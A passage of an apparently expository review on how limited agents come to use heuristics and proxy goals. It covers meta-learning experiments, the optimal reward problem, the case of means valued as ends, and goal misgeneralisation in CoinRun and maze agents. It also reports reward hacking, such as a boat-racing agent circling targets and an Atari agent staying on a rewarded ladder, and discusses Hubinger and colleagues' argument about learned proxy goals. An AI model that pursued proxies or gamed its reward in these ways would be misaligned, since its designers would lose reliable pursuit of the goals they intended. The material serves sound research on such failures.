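The network had to compare pairs of options, each described by four numerical cues. In the researchers' artificial environments, an option's true value was a weighted sum of its cues plus noise, so the probability that option A beat option B was

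P(A wins) = Φ( w · (x_A − x_B) / (√2 σ) ),

where x_A and x_B are the cues of the two options, w is the list of weights, σ is the size of the noise and Φ is a function that turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. A task consisted of ten such comparisons with the same weights. For each new task the researchers drew new weights at random, so the network could not memorise them.

The network was recurrent, so it carried a memory from one comparison to the next. At each comparison, it took in the previous pair and the correct answer, updated its memory, and estimated the four weights and the uncertainty of each. It then applied these estimates to the new pair.

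Learning therefore happened on two timescales. During training on a very large number of tasks, an algorithm slowly adjusted the network's parameters to improve its predictions. The parameters then stayed fixed, and the network learned about a new task only through changes in its memory. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The slow process corresponds to the evolution and experience in Lieder and Griffiths' account, and the fast one to a person facing an unfamiliar choice.

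The training algorithm minimised

expected prediction error + β · KL[ q(Θ) ‖ p(Θ) ].

The prediction error is the sum, over the ten comparisons, of the negative log of the probability the network gave to the right answer. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q, the learned distribution over the network's parameters Θ, departs from a default distribution p. It can be read as the number of bits needed to store the network. The number β sets the penalty per bit. When β is zero, the network can be as complicated as its architecture allows. Binz and colleagues chose a default that favours parameters of zero, so a strong penalty leaves only the most useful connections.

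### Three environments, three strategies

Binz and colleagues trained networks in three versions of this environment. In the first, the cues always came in order of importance, but the network had to learn from feedback whether a high value helped or hurt. In the second, high values always helped, but the cues came in random order. The third gave neither kind of information.

To see which strategy a network had learned, they measured how unequal its estimated weights were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

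G(w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ),

where d is the number of cues and every weight counts as positive. Equal weights give 0. With four cues, putting all the weight on one gives 0.75, the highest possible value.

With β at 0.01, when the order of the cues was known, the coefficients were close to the maximum, meaning the network based its decisions on a single cue. When their directions were known, the coefficients were close to zero, which amounts to tallying with numerical cues. With neither kind of information, the coefficients covered the whole range, because the network worked out separate weights for each task. Strong pressure towards simplicity therefore didn't always produce a known heuristic.

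By contrast, the networks trained without the penalty leaned towards using one cue or weighting the cues equally early in a task, when they had seen few comparisons, but moved to more complicated combinations as they received more answers. Binz and colleagues conclude that adaptation to an environment is not enough to explain heuristics unless the agent also has limited resources.

Later work by some of the same researchers makes that conclusion less secure. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks without a penalty. The language model Claude 2 had written the training tasks to resemble real ones, with about 7,000 tasks for each of the three conditions. On the tenth comparison, the average Gini coefficients were 0.34 with a known order, 0.07 with known directions and 0.18 with neither.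 The researchers describe these as the same three strategies.

The match is good for equal weights but loose for the single cue. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would give a coefficient of 0.38, so a network that averages 0.34 favours the top cue but probably still uses the others. The two studies suggest that the environment determines which heuristic a learner leans towards, and the penalty makes it adopt that heuristic fully. Jagadish and colleagues say that their models largely leave out cognitive limits, but that the training data may reflect such limits because the language model learned from text written by people with limited minds.

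The penalty in these experiments depends on how much storage a rule needs, not on how long it takes to run, and a short rule can take as long as a long one. A 2017 model by Lieder and two colleagues instead penalized each step of computation. According to Binz and colleagues, it arrived at take-the-best, guessing, and a new mixture of take-the-best and satisficing, but methods that build strategies out of small steps have trouble producing equal weights. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) reviews a 2020 study in which Dasgupta and colleagues varied the size of a network that learned to estimate probabilities by changing its number of hidden units. Small networks reproduced several well-known human errors, such as neglecting how common something is.

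### Three experiments with people

Binz and colleagues then gave similar tasks to students in Marburg. The students saw two aliens with numerical attributes, picked the one they expected to win a sports competition, and learned the result straight away. Each student did 30 tasks of ten comparisons. All the attributes were shown on the screen for free, whereas earlier studies had found one-reason decisions mainly when people had to pay for information or retrieve it from memory.

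| What the students knew | Cues | Students | Correct | Strategy that best described them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | 4 | 28 | 68% | Single cue, 23 of 28 |
| High values always help | 4 | 24 | 74% | Equal weights, 24 of 24 |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 72% | The penalised network, 22 of 27 |
| Neither | 4 | 23 | 57% | Unclear |

The strategies matched the predictions in the first three rows. The researchers had planned the experiment in the last row as the third, but only 14 of the 23 students did better than chance, so they repeated it with two cues. The students did not improve from one task to the next in any experiment, which suggests they already had their strategies when they arrived.

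The size of the penalty also helped explain differences between people. In the first experiment, the network described 12 students better than the single-cue rule did, and their choices fit a weaker penalty than the other students' choices, as if they had more capacity. In all three experiments, students whose choices fit a stronger penalty tended to answer faster. This is good evidence that the penalty tracks something about mental effort, since the researchers fitted it only to choices, not to response times.

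A simpler explanation for part of the result is that telling people which attribute is the best predictor may prompt them to use it, whatever their mental limits. This would not explain the response times.

### Slot machines

An earlier study, *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019), used a similar penalty in a problem where the agent has to gather its own information. It trained recurrent networks on a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines with different average payouts that the player doesn't know. The player has ten pulls to get the highest total. A simple strategy is to always pull the arm that looks better so far, but the player may then never find out that the other arm is better. A more sophisticated strategy also takes into account how uncertain the player is about each arm's average payout.

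The networks earned more as Binz and Endres relaxed the penalty. The most heavily penalised networks chose mainly by the estimated difference in payout. With lighter penalties, the networks gradually behaved more like an unrestricted network, which also responds to uncertainty. The training did not prescribe either strategy.

Binz and Endres compared the networks with 44 people who had each played 20 such games. For 42 of them, the family of penalised networks explained their choices much better than a rule based only on estimated payouts. Of the six penalties tested, the second strongest fitted nine people best, the third strongest nine, the second weakest 20 and the weakest six. The third weakest fitted nobody best, and Binz and Endres could not explain this gap.

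### Do language models choose by cost?

These networks were tiny, and their designers penalized them for complexity. Developers usually train large language models to give good answers and may never penalize them for length, so it's less obvious that such models would choose a strategy based on how much computation it takes.

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed between 3 and 16 variables and a series of trials, and the model had to find the two variables that determined the outcome. It could test one pair at a time, which takes little memory, or work by elimination, listing all the pairs and crossing out those that each trial ruled out. The models mostly tested pairs when there were three variables and moved towards elimination when there were more.

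The exceptions are puzzles with logical rules such as "exactly one of the two is on". Under these rules, a single trial rules out few pairs, so keeping a long list brings little benefit. The DeepSeek models used elimination less for these puzzles, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all. Hu and colleagues infer that the models are sensitive to the balance between benefit and effort, although no reward in the training depended on effort.

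The data do not fully support that inference. Hu and colleagues did not measure how much work either strategy would have taken on the same puzzle, and the models could have learned from human writing which strategy people use for each kind of problem. The number of pairs and trials also explained only a modest part of the variation in strategy. Neither strategy is a heuristic in the strict sense, because both can use all the trials and reach an answer with certainty.

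*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) provides a clearer test because it sets an explicit charge for information. Eight models played a game in which they chose a basket of prizes and could first spend 2 points to reveal each hidden quantity. Random choice would earn 150 points on average, and the best possible play about 184. People earned 161, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each earned 163. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose without revealing anything and earned 147. GPT-4o Mini revealed so many quantities that it earned 143, less than it would have earned by choosing at random. These models are old now, but the results show that a system can be good at language and still be bad at deciding how much information to buy.

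Most studies of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, find that these models are poor at adjusting how much compute they use. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compares two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4. The ordinary version got 79 per cent of problems right with about 380 tokens (fragments of text) per answer. The reasoning version got 72 per cent with about 6,070. When the researchers limited it to 1,024 tokens, it fell to 53 per cent, although the ordinary version's results show that a much shorter method was enough. A learner that chose its strategy by how much compute it required would have switched to a shorter method.

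Newer agents show a similar pattern. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), on tasks that agents solved at every effort setting, they still spent far more at high settings and did not return to the efficient route they had taken at lower ones. Turning reasoning off could also be wasteful. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls, against 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), a small study of two open models from OpenAI, changing the reasoning budget made almost no difference to how closely the models' effort across tasks matched that of people, though the statistical tests were inconclusive.

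Language models write more when a puzzle is larger, as Hu and colleagues also found. This suggests that they respond to difficulty, but there is little evidence so far that they respond reliably to a penalty for writing more.

### Saving effort or guarding against scarce data

Heuristics suit their environments according to both the resource-rational view and the ecological view of Gigerenzer and his colleagues. The two views differ on why an agent with more computing power would or wouldn't give up its heuristics.

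The disagreement concerns the two terms of Lieder and Griffiths' formula. If a heuristic wins because the cost term is large for its rivals, it should lose its advantage as the penalty for computation falls, as in the example with the three strategies. If it wins because its rivals predict worse from the available data, it should keep its advantage even without a penalty. Take-the-best beat regression for this second reason in the contest across 20 data sets. If strategies earned 100 points for a correct answer and lost λ points for each cue they used, take-the-best would average 71 − 2.4λ on new cases and regression 68 − 7.7λ. Regression would score lower even if λ were zero. Only more data, or a better way of using the same data, could reverse the order.

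Experiments on people support the idea that they use heuristics partly to save effort. In a 2003 study that Binz and colleagues review, 72 per cent of participants used take-the-best when they had to hold other things in memory, compared with 56 per cent when they did not. The memory load did not change the data available to them, so the added effort of thinking moved people towards the heuristic. But more than half used it without the load, so effort may not be the only reason.

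The networks of Binz and colleagues show both influences. A shortage of answers made the networks without the penalty lean towards heuristics at first, but this faded within the ten comparisons of a task. With the penalty, the networks kept to the heuristic throughout, even though they saw just as many answers.

This seems to favour the resource-rational side, but the penalty can be interpreted in two ways. Binz and Endres point out that training on N examples with a penalty of β is mathematically the same as ordinary Bayesian learning, with no special penalty, from N/β examples, so training on 8,000 examples with β at 8 is equivalent to learning from 1,000. A heavily penalised network can therefore represent an agent with little storage or one with little past experience, and Binz and Endres say they would like a method for telling the two apart. The simulations show that limits can produce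 heuristics, but they cannot show that the limit has to be computational.

A larger training run with both more data and more parameters would not distinguish the two views either, because both would predict that heuristics fade. A researcher would have to increase the computing power while holding the data fixed, or the reverse.

The prediction that heuristics fade also assumes that something re-optimizes the strategy when computation becomes more or less scarce. The trained networks had fixed parameters, so a faster computer would have run the same single-cue rule more quickly. The researchers had to train with a lower penalty to get a more elaborate strategy. The Phi-4 result is similar but in the opposite direction, since the model learned computation-heavy habits when computation was plentiful and kept them when it became scarce.

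### The goal stayed fixed

In all of these networks, the limits affected how the agent made decisions, but the researchers fixed what counted as success. The alien game and its simulated versions rewarded correct predictions, and the slot machines gave points. We can therefore learn little about values from these results. For example, the single-cue network relied on the most important cue, but in each new task it used feedback to learn whether high or low values of that cue won. It used the cue only to predict the winner. A network with a heuristic value would have kept choosing high cue values after they stopped winning.

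Binz and colleagues also trained a separate network for each environment and tested it in that same environment. A network that had learned to rely on the first cue was therefore never tested where that cue was the least important. It would probably have done badly there, because the penalty had removed most of the connections it would need to use the other cues. Its goal would have stayed the same, but it would have been less competent at achieving it.

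These results make it plausible that learners with limited capacity acquire heuristics for making decisions, but they give no direct evidence that such learners acquire proxy values. Testing that would require an experiment in which the capacity limits can shape the agent's internal reward, which the agent maximises, while the designer's measure of success stays the same.

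## The case that limited agents do better with proxy goals

Around 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg ran experiments that searched for the internal reward that would make a limited agent score highest on the designer's fixed measure of success. They call this the optimal reward problem. The best reward was often a proxy, and an agent that pursued it scored higher on the designer's measure than the same agent did when it pursued the designer's goal directly.

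### Two rewards for one agent

Most work on reinforcement learning uses a single reward function both to score the agent and to guide it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the two jobs. The objective reward expresses what the designer wants, such as one point for each worm that a simulated bird eats, while the internal reward guides the agent. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, defines the best internal reward as

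R* = argmax { E[U(h)] }, maximising over the internal rewards R in a chosen set.

Here h is the history that results when an agent with internal reward R acts in its environment, and U(h) is the designer's score for that history. If the set of internal rewards includes the objective reward, the best reward in the set scores at least as high as the objective reward. Whether another reward scores higher depends on the agent and the environment.

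In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the agent optimises a proxy because the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly. In the optimal reward problem, the designer can specify the goal exactly but may still do better by giving the agent a different one.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) applies the same definition to animals. Evolution takes the place of the designer, reproductive success replaces the designer's score, and the internal reward stands for whatever an animal finds rewarding from birth.

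### Six kinds of agent

An agent has settings besides its reward, such as how far ahead it plans, how it learns and what it remembers. Sorg and colleagues sort agents by how freely the designer can choose these settings and by whether the internal reward may differ from the objective reward.

| | Settings the designer already uses | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
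|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table can never lower the designer's score, because each move only adds options. Sorg and colleagues claim that E often does strictly better than B, so a well-chosen internal reward recovers part of the score lost to the limits. C and F should do equally well, because an agent without limits already gets the highest possible score by pursuing the objective reward. If so, proxies become less useful as the limits loosen, provided the designer chooses the reward again each time.

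Finding the true B and E would take far too much computation, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D, the same limited agent with a different goal.

### A bird that cannot see far enough

The bird lives in a grid of three rows and three columns. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and a worm sits at one of these dead ends. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

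In the first experiment, the bird always sees the worm but can only plan a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it needs to look eight steps ahead to foresee a reward. If it looks three steps ahead and is five steps from the worm, it foresees no reward on any path, so it moves at random.

Sorg and colleagues searched over internal rewards of the form

R(s, a) = β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

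where c is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in situation s. The second term is zero for an action the bird took there on the previous step and approaches one for an action it has not taken there for a long time. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, this is the objective reward.

They tuned the two weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird acts at random whatever its reward, so tuning made no difference. At depth 8 and above, the objective reward was already optimal. In between, the tuned reward helped a great deal, and at some depths it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. A bird rewarded for doing something new searches the grid systematically, which brings the worm within its planning range.

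### A bird that cannot see the worm

In the second experiment, the bird can plan arbitrarily far ahead, but it sees the worm only when standing on it. It doesn't remember where it has looked since its last meal, and it predicts the future from its present situation alone.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
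| Tuned internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | about 23,000 |

The bird rewarded only for worms did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. After it found a worm, its model predicted more worms in the same place, so it kept searching there while the new worm was in another corridor. The unbounded agent remembered which dead ends it had checked. With the tuned reward, the limited bird scored about 65 per cent as much as the unbounded agent, although its predictions about food were still wrong.

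The tuned weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions not taken recently. An action last taken in the same situation ten steps ago earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/10), or about 0.89, which is roughly six times the reward for a worm. Without the small reward for eating, the bird would have no reason to eat a worm when it found one. But most of its internal reward comes from variety, which the designer does not value.

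This proxy goal helps because the agent is limited, which is close to the definition of a heuristic value. However, part of the gain may come from extra memory in the reward function. Calculating c requires a record of when the bird last took each action in each situation, and the bird with the objective reward had no access to such a record. Sorg says in the thesis that the work ignores the resources needed to compute the reward, and that a reward based on a complicated history could need a lot of memory. The planning-depth experiment has the same weakness.

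### If the food stayed put

The published experiments do not test the variety-seeking bird in a world where each new worm appears exactly where the last one was. Judging by its weights, the bird would probably keep leaving the food to wander. If it stood still and ate at every step, it would earn 0.147 per step, because it would always be repeating its last action. A tour of all three corridors takes 16 moves and repeats none of them, so it would earn about 0.989 × (1 − 1/16), or 0.93 per step, even if the bird ate nothing.

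The bird with the objective reward should do well in this world. Its mistake was to expect food where it had found food before, and here that expectation would be correct. The proxy reward that made a bird thousands of times more successful in the earlier environment would make it less successful here.

A similar inference applies if the bird stays in the original world with the same reward but gains a perfect memory. Even if it then ate as often as the unbounded agent, eating would contribute only 0.147 × 0.1153, or about 0.017, to its reward per step, out of a total close to one. The bird would therefore mostly use its better planning to find more variety. Walking into a wall counts as an action like any other in the reward, so a strong planner might add such useless actions to its tour to avoid repeating the useful ones.

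### Fish or bait

The thesis comes closer to testing a fixed reward in an experiment that limits how long the agent lives. The agent lives in a grid with a supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, but the agent can only get a fish if it carries a worm past several barriers without eating it. The agent starts with no knowledge of the grid and learns by trial and error.

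Sorg searched for the best internal reward for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best internal reward for these lifetimes strongly rewarded eating worms and strongly penalised eating fish, which reverses the designer's ranking. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised eating worms, which kept worms from distracting the agent while it learned to fish. Agents that kept the designer's ranking switched to fish only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

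Sorg then plotted the progress of two agents, one with a reward tuned for 25,000 steps and the other for 26,000. The first agent soon found the worms and kept eating them. The second earned little while it learned to fish, but its total was higher by step 26,000. Even with a longer life, the first agent would have no reason to start fishing, because its reward makes fish something to avoid. It would collect more worms but fall further behind an agent that fished.

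### Proxies that survive a change of environment

Some tuned rewards depend less on the world in which they were found. In two further experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a model of its surroundings that was wrong in one respect. In the Dark Room world, two neighbouring squares look identical to the bird, so it cannot predict where it will come out. In the Windy world, a fan pushes the bird away from the worm, but in the bird's model, its movements do not depend on where the worm is.

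With the objective reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, or kept trying to push past the fan. The tuned reward made the bird take the long way round. It combined a reward for eating, a small bonus for trying new things and a large penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong. The researchers then tried each world's tuned reward in the other world.

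| Internal reward | Dark Room, worms per step | Windy, worms per step |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Tuned for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Tuned for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best behaviour that avoids the difficult place | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Both rewards transferred with almost no loss. Sorg suggests that internal rewards should often transfer, because an agent works out how to get what it wants in each environment, whereas a fixed habit does not adapt. The two worlds are only modest evidence for this because, although they look different, the bird does better in both by avoiding the one place it models badly. If the only route to the worm ran through the dark room, the same penalty could keep the bird from eating at all.

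This penalty shrinks as the agent improves, unlike the reward for variety, which is just as large for a bird that already knows where the worm is. When a model is correct, its average prediction error is zero, so the penalty nearly disappears. A bird with a better sensor would have little reason to avoid the dark room and could take the shorter path through it. The experiments did not include such a bird, but the effect follows from the penalty's definition. The bonus for trying new things also shrinks with experience. Whether a proxy keeps influencing the agent after it stops being useful may therefore depend on whether it weakens as the agent's limitations do.

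A proxy goal based on the agent's uncertainty can still lead to wasted effort. In another of Sorg's experiments, the agent hunts a monster in a cave full of hidden pits, with only one arrow. Planning for every way its beliefs might change would take too much computation, so it plans with an average of the possible caves and gets a bonus for visiting places it is uncertain about. The bonus raised its average score from 0.266 to 0.508 per game. But the agent sometimes kept locating pits after it had worked out where the monster was.

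### Play, comparison and cheap proxies

Singh and colleagues use similar experiments to explain why animals play. Their agent lives in a grid with two boxes, whose positions differ from one life to the next. In one version, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes contain food only in the second half. The researchers tried 54,000 internal rewards. Under the best one, a hungry agent received −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box was slightly rewarded even when the agent got nothing to eat. The agent spent the first half of its life opening boxes, so when the food arrived, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. Some other rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents neglected to eat.

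The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues cite, give a general reason for proxy goals. If people fully understood the causes and statistics of their world, evolution would do best by making them want as many descendants as possible. Because they don't, evolution does better if they also value intermediate things such as food and sex. Samuelson and Swinkels also discuss why people stay afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and a person who tests a guess about a snake may not survive to learn from it, so a general fear is safer.

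*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues that pursuing a proxy directly saves computation for neural networks, as it does for evolved animals. A network with limited compute may perform better in training if it pursues a convenient proxy than if it has to derive every choice from the intended goal. A proxy can also take less information to specify. Avoiding pain, for example, is easier to specify than having many descendants, because pain is closely tied to what the body senses. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect pressure for fast or compact networks to favour goals that are easy to pursue or describe. They did not test this prediction experimentally.

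People get used to improvements in their lives and compare what they have with what they expected or might have had. These traits may have a similar explanation. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) simulated agents whose internal reward depended on such expectations and comparisons as well as on the task reward. These agents were less happy, in the sense that they received less internal reward, but they learned faster and earned more from the task than agents with the task reward alone. Comparison made them dissatisfied with an acceptable option, so they kept looking for a better one. The same reward hurt performance when there were many similar options or when nothing limited the comparisons, because the agents kept searching with little left to gain.

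### Caring less about the distant future

An agent can also have a proxy goal because it values the right things over the wrong time horizon. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below one. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives substantial weight to rewards about 100 steps away, and one with γ = 0.9 to rewards about 10 steps away.

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 in 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.99²⁰, or 2.45, so the agent waits. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth only 0.36, so the agent takes the immediate reward. If the designer's discount factor is 0.99, an agent that uses 0.9 is pursuing a proxy. Sorg counts the choice of a discount factor as part of designing an agent's goals.

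Planning over a shorter horizon saves computation and can also produce a better plan, though people usually expect a worse one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues found in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that this can happen when an agent has to estimate from data how its environment works. The policy it finds with a shorter horizon can score higher on the designer's true horizon than the policy it finds by planning for that horizon directly.

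Their explanation resembles the one for take-the-best. A longer horizon lets the agent choose from more policies, and with little data some of these look good only because of chance errors in the model. A shorter horizon excludes many of these policies. This adds bias, since the agent neglects distant rewards, but it reduces variance. As data accumulate, the variance shrinks and the best horizon gets longer.

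The relevant limit here is data. A faster computer would let the agent calculate the long-horizon plan exactly, but the plan would still rest on a bad model. Like the contests between simple rules and regression, this complicates the idea that proxies exist to save effort. It also suggests how the proxy could fail later. An agent that learned to discount heavily when it had little data would still neglect the distant future once it had enough data to plan for it, unless something adjusted its discount factor.

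### Means valued as ends

Many of these proxies are means to what the designer wants. Exploring helps the bird find worms, and opening boxes leads to food. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that when an agent values a means for its own sake, the result can be much worse than a little wasted time.

Their example has three states. In the waiting state, the agent gets 0 per step, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the means, where it gets −1 and can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the end, where it gets a large reward M and then returns to the waiting state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent gets by always moving on:

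average = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 0.97. An agent that stays at the means forever averages −1, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the agent's internal reward is 1 at the means instead of −1, and still 100 at the end. If the agent always moves on, its internal reward averages 0.99 per step, because it spends about 98 per cent of its time waiting. If it stays at the means, it gets 1 on every step. Staying therefore maximizes its internal reward, even though the reward at the end is a hundred times the reward at the means.

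Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this example. They consider internal rewards of the form

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the designer's reward for a state and V is the state's value, meaning how much better than average the agent's future rewards will be if it starts there and acts optimally. A positive β means that the agent treats good prospects as if they were good in themselves. However small β is, an agent that maximises r̂ ends up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

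Marklund and colleagues consider only agents that maximise their reward perfectly. The same example gives a different result for an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, adds up the rewards and replans after every step. The table gives the designer's average reward for M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

| Planning depth | Internal reward equals the designer's | Internal reward values the means at 1 |
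|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 0.97 |
| Two or more steps | 0.97 | −1 |

An agent that looks one step ahead and shares the designer's reward never leaves the waiting state, because it can foresee only the penalty for the means. If it also values the means at 1, it leaves. Once it reaches the means, it can see the end one step away and moves on, so the proxy gets it the best possible score. An agent that looks two steps ahead doesn't need the proxy, and having the same one gets it the worst possible score. At the means, it compares moving on now, for a total of 100, with staying one step and then moving on, for 101. It stays, and because it faces the same comparison at every later step, it never moves on.

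This is a toy example, and its numbers make a dramatic result more likely. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble mainly in environments where the agent cannot often reach the highly rewarded states but can easily return to states that are promising yet unrewarding in themselves. They also say their definition of mixing r and V is probably too strict to hold exactly in real systems.

A milder version of the problem appeared in a 2018 study, described by Marklund and colleagues, in which agents learned Atari games from a reward model trained on human judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The reward model rewarded reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. It could collect that reward repeatedly, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

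This error came from a wrong assumption about how people judge play. The usual method for learning a reward assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens during it, but they tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns V instead of r even from unlimited data. An agent can therefore come to value means as ends even with enough data and computation.

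### Rewards for progress that leave the goal alone

Designers have a safer way to encourage progress. In an experiment from 1998, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a bonus for moving towards its destination but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to prevent this. If Φ(s) measures how promising a state is, the designer adds

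γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains when it makes progress and pays when it goes back, so riding in circles brings no profit. The addition can speed up learning, but the policies that were best before are still best.

Singh and colleagues point out that this guarantee does little for an agent that can never reach the best policy. The bird that cannot see its worm gets stuck when it follows the best plan for finding food under its faulty model. A bonus that doesn't change which plan is best would leave it stuck. The bird needs a reward that permanently changes what it pursues, and such a reward can do harm once the limit is gone.

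### Whether ordinary training would find such goals

The main objection to applying these results to modern AI is that a separate search chose the internal rewards. The search ran an agent with each candidate reward for thousands of steps and kept the reward that led to the best score. The researchers had also picked the variables that made up the rewards, such as how recently the bird took an action, because they expected them to help with a particular limit. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters of one network in small steps, and the network has no separate part labelled as its reward. It could get better at its task by learning new habits or making better predictions, without acquiring new goals.

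Sorg's thesis weakens one part of this objection. It introduces an algorithm that adjusts an agent's internal reward during a single lifetime, in small steps that follow the gradient of the designer's score. The algorithm improved the rewards of agents that planned too few steps ahead or had inaccurate models, so finding useful proxies does not require searching over thousands of separate lifetimes. But these agents had a built-in planner, and the algorithm could change only their reward. Training that can change a whole network might improve its planning or memory instead.

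A result in the same thesis shows that any policy can be described as maximising an internal reward, so saying that an agent has one can mean very little. The reward is 0 for the action that the policy would choose and −1 for every other action. An agent that maximises this reward follows the policy exactly, in any environment. Such a reward amounts to a list of instructions, and it would not lead the agent to find new ways to achieve anything when its surroundings changed. Evidence that training produces proxy goals would have to come from agents that find new ways to achieve the same thing in changed surroundings.

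The bird experiments support one premise of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, that a limited agent can score higher by pursuing a proxy. They do not establish that gradient training would find that proxy. A direct test would be to train networks with different amounts of memory on worms alone, then let them see the worm at all times and check whether those with less memory still explored.

The objection has less force when people choose the reward. Designers often reward intermediate steps because an agent rewarded only at the end learns too slowly. OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which Marklund and colleagues also cite, got points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle among the same few targets without finishing the race. Here the designers, rather than an outer search, chose a proxy to help a limited learner, and training then taught the agent to pursue it.

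## The case that training environments, not limits, produce proxy goals

An agent can also learn a proxy goal when it has plenty of memory, data and time to think. Alice's bookings fitted two sets of weights equally well, so more computing power would not have helped her flight assistant tell which was right. The same problem occurs whenever pursuing the proxy earns exactly as much reward as pursuing the intended goal in every training case. If most proxy goals arise this way, developers can prevent them by changing the training tasks, and adding capacity will help little.

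### Running past the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralisation. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

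The agent touched the coin fairly often, though apparently by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that an agent of this kind got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 levels, while a simple script that kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the small gap. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent scored almost the same.

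Koch and colleagues then trained more agents, with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the training levels. The more often the coin moved during training, the less often the agent ignored it in the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which studied the same failure, describes 2 per cent as enough to prevent it. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each training level, and the agent still learned to collect it wherever it was.

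These results are strong evidence that the first agent's network was large enough to represent the intended goal, because the same kind of network learned to go for the coin once a few levels required it. The first agent also had plenty of training data. Its 100,000 levels varied in layout, which taught it to move skilfully through new ones, but the coin was always at the far right.

### Corners, colours and keys

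Koch and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. They trained one agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They trained another to reach a yellow gem placed at random, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. The agent could not have learned from its training whether the designers cared about yellow things or about gems, so its choice was a mistake only if they wanted gems.

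In a third maze, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen. Marklund and colleagues' agents also valued a means as an end, but this agent did so because keys were scarce relative to chests in training.

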